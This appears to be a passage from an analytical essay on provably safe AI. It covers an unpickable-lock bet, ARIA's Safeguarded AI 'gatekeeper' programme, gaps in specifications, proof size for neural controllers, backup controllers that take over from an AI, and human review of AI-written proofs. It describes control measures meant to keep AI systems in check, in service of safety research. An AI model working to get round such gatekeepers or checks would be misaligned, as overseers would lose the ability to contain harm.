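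No physical claim depended on either result. The Kepler conjecture is about perfect balls in unlimited space, and we can measure how tightly real oranges pack by weighing a crate. Lorenz's equations come from physics, but Tucker (2013), in *The Lorenz attractor exists*, describes them as a simplified model for convection, the circulation of a fluid heated from below. They reduce the flow to three numbers. Tucker proved that these equations are chaotic, but only experiments or better models can show whether a particular fluid is.

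Both cases show that missing mathematics can delay a proof for years when no world model is involved. Engineers can also apply Immler's verified methods to their own equations without rebuilding the theory.

### Which projects leave evidence behind

The five cases are a small, non-random sample. A team that gave up because its library lacked a definition left no verified system in which researchers could count bugs, and it probably published nothing. Looking only at finished systems therefore makes missing mathematics seem less important than it is.

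Cases from mathematics are biased in the other direction. Mathematicians who build large formal libraries tend to choose famous theorems, most of which aren't about the physical world. Their projects can show how long a library takes to build, but not how much safer it makes a machine. A fairer comparison would list attempted safety proofs, including abandoned ones, and record what stopped each of them, but no such list seems to exist.

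### The lock that nobody can pick

The bet between Zac Hatfield-Dodds and Ben Goldhaber about an unpickable lock could provide a cleaner test. In the comments under *Provably Safe AI*, they agreed these terms:

- By the end of 2026, somebody must have a formally verified design and have manufactured at least three matching locks. Otherwise Hatfield-Dodds wins.
- If the locks exist, experts have until the end of 2027 to pick one, for example in an open challenge at the hacker conference Defcon.
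- The design must allow at least a thousand different keys, and the experts must be able to study it in advance.
- The staff of the forum LessWrong settle any dispute.

Goldhaber staked $1,000 against $10,000, so he breaks even if his chance of winning is one in eleven, or about 9%. His later estimate of below 10% was close to that threshold. He did not concede, because he was unsure how far AI alone might speed up the work.

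By early December 2026, no verified design appeared to have been published, but a few weeks is very little time to design, verify and manufacture one. The nearest thing to an attempt was a lock by a hobbyist called Works By Design. Hackaday's *Defeating The [Works By Design]’s Unpickable Lock* (2026) reported in May that somebody had defeated it. It does not seem to have had a formal proof, so it would not have counted.

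Commenters on the Hackaday article ran into the difficulty that any proof would face. One argued that operating a lock always changes something inside it that a sensitive enough instrument could detect from outside. Another replied that a lock can be unpickable only if the effort allowed is limited. In the discussion of the bet, a commenter asked whether an electronic key with pressure sensors and adjustable cuts would count as a pick.

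Omohundro answered that every security claim is relative to a stated class of attackers. He would separate the part of the lock that reads the key from the part that checks it, so that nothing an attacker can touch contains information about the correct key. The design is promising, but the proof would have to cover vibration, wear and manufacturing tolerances, or assume that they reveal nothing about the key.

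| What happens | Who wins | What it would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody makes three verified locks by the end of 2026 | Hatfield-Dodds | Very little, unless a team tried and recorded what stopped it |
| Somebody makes them and an expert picks one | Hatfield-Dodds | The model of the lock, or the definition of picking, left something out |
| Somebody makes them and serious attempts fail | Goldhaber | Engineers can model a small device well enough for a proof to be useful |
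| It is unclear whether anyone made them, or no expert seriously tries | Neither, and each gives half the stake to charity | At most, that somebody could complete the proof |

A win for Goldhaber would be strong evidence against the view that physical models can never be good enough. It would show that missing mathematics had been the main obstacle only if the team had spent most of its time formalising mechanics, and relatively little measuring locks or arguing about what counts as picking.

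Probably nobody will build the lock, even though AI made formal proofs far less work to write during the period of the bet. That would suggest that the work of writing proofs was not the only obstacle, but a lack of interest or funding would explain the outcome just as well.

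## Whether specifications, proof size or human review bind first

Hatfield-Dodds and Goldhaber had to agree on what counts as picking a lock before they could bet on an unpickable one. Neither more mathematics nor measurements of locks would have settled that. Anyone who wants a safety proof must similarly decide what counts as harm. Even then, the proof may be too large to complete, or nobody may have time to check what an AI has written. Any of these problems could matter more than the two obstacles in the main dispute.

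### How ARIA changed its plans

The British funding agency ARIA has had to choose which of these problems to fund through its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme. In *Safeguarded AI*, Dalrymple (2024) designed the programme around a "gatekeeper", which would let an AI system operate in the world only with a checked proof that it is unlikely to cause harm there. In May 2026 the new director, Nora Ammann, published a second version of the plan, also titled *Safeguarded AI*, which differs from the first in some important ways.

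| Part of the programme | First thesis (2024) | Version 2.0 (May 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Machine learning | A separate track to adapt leading AI models for writing world models, finding proofs and training controllers that are easy to verify | Cancelled, with its £18 million moved to tooling |
| First applications | Physical and operational systems, such as electricity grids, supply chains and clinical trials | Cybersecurity |
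| Kinds of system to model | Not only finite, discrete or deterministic ones | The same aim, in nearly the same words |
| Wider goal | International agreement to use powerful AI only behind gatekeepers | Making society more resilient, since that agreement now looks less likely |

In the interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained why ARIA cancelled the machine-learning track. AI had improved faster than he expected, so he thought most of the abilities the track was meant to develop would soon arrive without ARIA's help. ARIA turned to software, he said, because it needed to make a difference sooner and because people learn from their mistakes faster in information technology than in most other fields. He also wanted tools that would help people oversee AI systems doing long research projects.

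ARIA later dropped a planned funding call for physical applications. It explains on its *Safeguarded AI* programme page that the call was meant to demonstrate a safer way of deploying AI than a general-purpose chat service. The plan assumed that companies might not make dangerous AI openly available, which ARIA says progress has proved wrong. The agency is now spending £22 million on eight cybersecurity projects, while the physical projects it had already funded continue.

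One argument that missing mathematics is the main obstacle is that ARIA moved its money to formal tools. The new plan includes research on which systems people can describe formally. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), the call for cybersecurity proposals, also reports that engineers often lack the formal descriptions they need even to state a security property. For example, the behaviour of a processor's instructions is usually described only in prose, in manuals hundreds of pages long.

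Someone who thinks the main obstacle is checking the model can point to the choice of applications. The call describes the digital attack surface as "bounded and, in principle, fully characterisable", a description that doesn't fit a road or a human body. The first thesis had already favoured easy cases, meaning applications that scientists understand well, can measure in enough detail and can predict without tiny errors in the starting data ruining the result. The difficulty was supposed to come from their many moving parts.

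ARIA's decisions don't settle the dispute, because ARIA explained them differently from either side. The tooling money also pays for much more than mathematics, including proof databases and ways for people to review proofs. And funders look for work that won't happen without their money, and that work may not address the binding constraint. Dalrymple dropped the machine-learning track because he expected others to do the work. By the same reasoning, ARIA could refuse to fund a Lean library that it expected AI companies to fill, even if safety proofs depended on it.

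### Deciding what counts as harm

In *Intent Formalization*, Lahiri (2026) argues that the main bottleneck in making AI-written software reliable is checking that a specification says what people want. Only the user knows what she meant, so there is no independent answer to check the specification against. In one example, an AI wrote a specification for a program that should list the elements two lists have in common, and expert reviewers rated the specification "strong". It required every element of the result to appear in both lists, with no repeats, but failed to require every common element to appear in the result. A program that always returns an empty list would therefore satisfy it.

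An automatic test can catch this mistake. For the lists 1, 2, 3 and 2, 3, 4, the right answer is 2, 3, and the faulty specification correctly accepts it. The test then removes the 3 from the answer and tries again. The specification accepts this too, so it is too weak. Across the full set of examples, such tests found three specifications that the experts had rated wrongly and two that were inconsistent because of copying errors.

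People can also answer questions about examples. In one study, 15 professional developers used a tool called TiCoder, which found inputs for which several AI-written programs gave different outputs. The developers then said which outputs were right. The share of programs they judged correctly rose from 40% to 84%. This is a large improvement for little effort, but the study was small and used short benchmark problems. It also relied on developers recognizing the right output.

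People may disagree about the right answer when physical harm is involved. One of Dalrymple's sample specifications allows the AI at most a one in 10,000 chance of harming somebody who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing. Suppose a hospital's ventilators would lose power on 100 nights in 10,000 without an AI managing the battery. With the AI, they lose power on only two nights, but on both they would have kept running without it. The AI prevents 100 failures and causes two, yet it violates the specification because two in 10,000 exceeds the limit. An AI that never does anything would satisfy the specification, even though the ventilators would still fail on 100 nights.

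A rule that limited the total number of failures would favour the useful AI. Many people would choose that rule for a battery, but choosing is harder for self-driving cars, which might prevent many deaths while killing some people who would have been safe with human drivers. A proof assistant can check a proof under either rule, and test drives can help estimate both numbers, but people have to choose the rule. Ammann wants research on how the groups affected by a system could agree on which risks are acceptable, including when people are unsure of their own preferences.

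We can add this problem to the earlier formula for total risk. Write H for harm as the specification defines it, and R for harm that people would recognise as harm. Any R either also counts as H or falls outside the specification. If γ is the probability of harm that falls outside it, then

P(R) ≤ P(H) + P(R and not H) ≤ ε + δ + γ.

In Hatfield-Dodds's example, a battery's voltage drops too low while some charge remains. If the specification mentions only charge, this failure counts toward γ. If it happens on one night in 1,000, γ is at least 0.001, even if the engineer has a perfect proof and an exact model of the charge. To fix this, she has to add voltage to the specification, and therefore to the world model, and support the addition with measurements. Finding a gap in the specification often creates more validation work.

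How large γ is depends on the kind of system. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), a report on a workshop at the University of Pennsylvania, describes safety as less well defined for chatbots and medical recommendations than for robots and control systems. By contrast, some software comes with most of its specification already written. Lahiri describes 3DGen, a system in which AI agents turned the published prose standards for 20 network data formats into formal specifications, and a verified tool then generated programs that read those formats correctly. The engineers who wrote the standards had already argued about what the formats should be.

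### Large proofs and large neural networks

For decades, the labour of writing proofs kept formal verification out of most software. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (Donaldson, 2026) reports that the seL4 operating-system kernel has 8,700 lines of C and about 165,000 lines of proof, or 19 lines of proof for every line of code. Updating the proofs for one new feature took around a person-year. The paper also cites a study of seL4 and other large projects, suggesting that the length of a proof grows with the square of the length of the statement.

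Donaldson worked on formal methods for twelve years, then largely gave them up for random testing because it could handle much bigger programs. He now thinks AI may make formal methods practical at that scale. The best models of late 2025 let him complete a sizeable proof in Lean, which he had never used before, and ARIA now funds him and his colleagues to verify the software that runs large language models. He therefore has a stake in the answer, but others report similar progress. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) describes how one person, using consumer AI subscriptions, built and verified a system in five weeks, from the application down to a chip design ready for manufacture. Earlier verified systems of this kind took expert teams years. The person was a specialist in formal methods, so most programmers could not expect the same result, and the verification was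 stronger for some layers than for others.

To verify a program in a proof assistant, software first has to turn the code and its specification into a list of statements to prove. According to a June 2026 presentation (Lean, 2026), this step "has not scaled so far" in either Lean or Rocq. This is an engineering problem rather than a matter of missing theorems, and people at Google and elsewhere are working on it.

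Many neural networks consist of simple units that either pass on a signal or output zero. Three hundred such units have 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, combinations of active and inactive units. A verifier can rule out many combinations at once, but in the worst case the work still grows exponentially with the number of units, and large networks have far more than 300. Donaldson points out that a language model can find a proof that people would have missed, but it cannot reduce the number of possible states.

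Ammann accepts that nobody may be able to write out a proof that a neural network controller will keep a power grid stable. She suggests instead that an AI train a second network to act as a certificate, V, and that a simple checker confirm V has the required properties. This avoids having to explain how the controller works.

The checker still has to confirm, for every state, that V does not rise on average under the controller. One simple way is to divide the possible states into small boxes and prove a bound for each box. If each quantity is split into 100 intervals, a car described by six quantities has 10¹² boxes. At a billion boxes a second, the check takes about 17 minutes. With twelve quantities, for the car and some of the traffic around it, it would take about 32 million years. Better methods use large boxes where the bound holds by a wide margin, or verify parts of the system separately.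 Progress on such methods would help verify neural controllers much more than adding another thousand theorems to Mathlib.

An engineer can also avoid proving anything about the network by letting it act only while a simple backup controller could still bring the machine to safety. In Dalrymple's version, the backup also takes over if the check before an action runs out of time. The engineer needs a theorem only about the backup and the switch, so the proof doesn't depend on the network's size. *Safe-SDL* (2026) recommends a similar approach for laboratories run by AI, in which the surrounding system would contain the AI's planning mistakes until people can verify the planner itself.

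This makes proof size a serious obstacle mainly where no backup could help. For example, no simple controller can recognise and undo bad medical advice the way one can stop a car. Verifying the software that runs the model would not prevent such advice either. Donaldson likes this software as a target because a language model computes its next word fragment by a precise mathematical function, which serves as a ready-made specification. A proof can show that the server computes this function correctly and keeps customers' data separate, but a verified server would still deliver instructions for making a poison if the function produced them.

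### Checking what AI has written

Ammann writes that as AI takes over the search for proofs, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", which people still have to read. The first thesis already required teams of people to audit every world model. AI can now formalise most of a textbook in about a week, so human review could easily become the slowest part of the process.

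How much a reviewer has to read depends on the project. CompCert, a verified compiler, is a favourable case. A compiler translates a program into instructions for a processor, and CompCert's final theorem is that this translation preserves the program's meaning. According to Donaldson, the project has 42,000 lines in Rocq: about 32,000 of proof, about 6,000 for the compiler, and the remaining 4,000 defining the languages involved. A reviewer can skip the proof and the compiler, which leaves less than a tenth of the total. She can also skip the definitions of the intermediate languages, because the theorem involves only the first and last languages.

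A world model is harder to review, because most of it consists of assumptions. For a model of a city's traffic, a reviewer would need to check the assumptions about how quickly drivers brake, how often pedestrians step into the road and what happens in fog. Reading the Lean code carefully may not tell her whether any of them are right, since she also needs to know where the numbers came from. If AI agents produce ten such models a day, she has ten times as much to check.

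AI can make the checking faster. Donaldson's group had to write a formal model of rules for graphics programs when the official rules were unclear and partly wrong. They compared it with the official text, several sets of tests, an existing checking program and the judgement of experts at Google. Every disagreement meant that at least one source was mistaken. A tool also generated small examples that the model allowed or ruled out, so people could look at cases instead of formulas. The resulting simpler rules became part of the official specification. Most of this work suits AI agents, though somebody still had to decide which source was right when they disagreed.

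The same method would work for a world model only if there were independent sources to compare it with, and AI agents that learned from the same textbooks are not independent. A set of test drives is a more useful comparison, but checking the model against test drives is validation rather than review.

ARIA supplements careful reading with attacks on the software. In its call, it warns that a specification may be incomplete, that the assumed threats may leave out real attacks, and that other assumptions may fail once people use the software. It therefore set aside £2–3 million for an independent team of attackers, roughly as much as for one of the teams building software. In each eight-week cycle, the builders write and prove software for six weeks, the attackers try to break it for a week, and everyone spends the last week learning from the attempt. A successful attack against correctly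 proved software would reveal a false assumption or a gap in the specification.

One of ARIA's sample projects is a program that decides which devices may connect to each other on a private network. The proof would show that only authorised devices can connect, but it assumes that the organisation has issued identities to the right people. An attacker who talks an employee into issuing a false identity could get in even though the theorem holds. ARIA deliberately excludes such attacks from its claim about the digital world, along with physical side channels and mistakes in setting up software. It estimates that attacks on code alone account for 30–40% of the cost of cyberattacks, so even perfect software would not prevent most of that cost.

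### From software to societies

The order of the obstacles depends on what people are trying to make safe. In ordinary software, the labour of proof was the main obstacle until about 2025. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, points to the high cost of verified software and the small number of engineers who could use the tools, and expects AI to ease both. As that happens, writing and reviewing specifications is likely to become the main constraint. Missing formalization is still an obstacle in one part of this field, because a proof about software on a particular processor needs a formal description of that processor. The manufacturer could supply that description, but adding to a library of general mathematics would not provide it.

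For a battery or a car's brakes, people mostly agree on what failure means, and a simple backup often makes a proof about a neural network unnecessary. Validation is the first obstacle for these devices, because engineers have to measure how grip and wear vary. Missing mathematics can delay a particular theorem, and specifications become harder to write when a car has to choose between risks to different people.

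In biology, scientists often lack a model worth checking. According to *Safe-SDL*, automated laboratories still need accurate formal models of chemical reactions and living systems before proofs about them mean much. Ammann concedes that for scientific models of epidemics, climate or the economy, it may be necessary to verify consistency rather than correctness. A proof could then show that the parts of an epidemic model do not contradict one another, for instance that nobody recovers in one part while remaining infectious in another. This would be useful to scientists, but it would fall far short of a safety guarantee because it could not show that the model predicts the next epidemic.

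Societies are harder still, because people change their behaviour in response to a system and disagree about what it should do. An AI that manages a city's traffic might shorten a million journeys but also send more lorries past one school. Better data would show how many children the lorries put at risk, but the city would still have to decide whether the shorter journeys were worth the risk.
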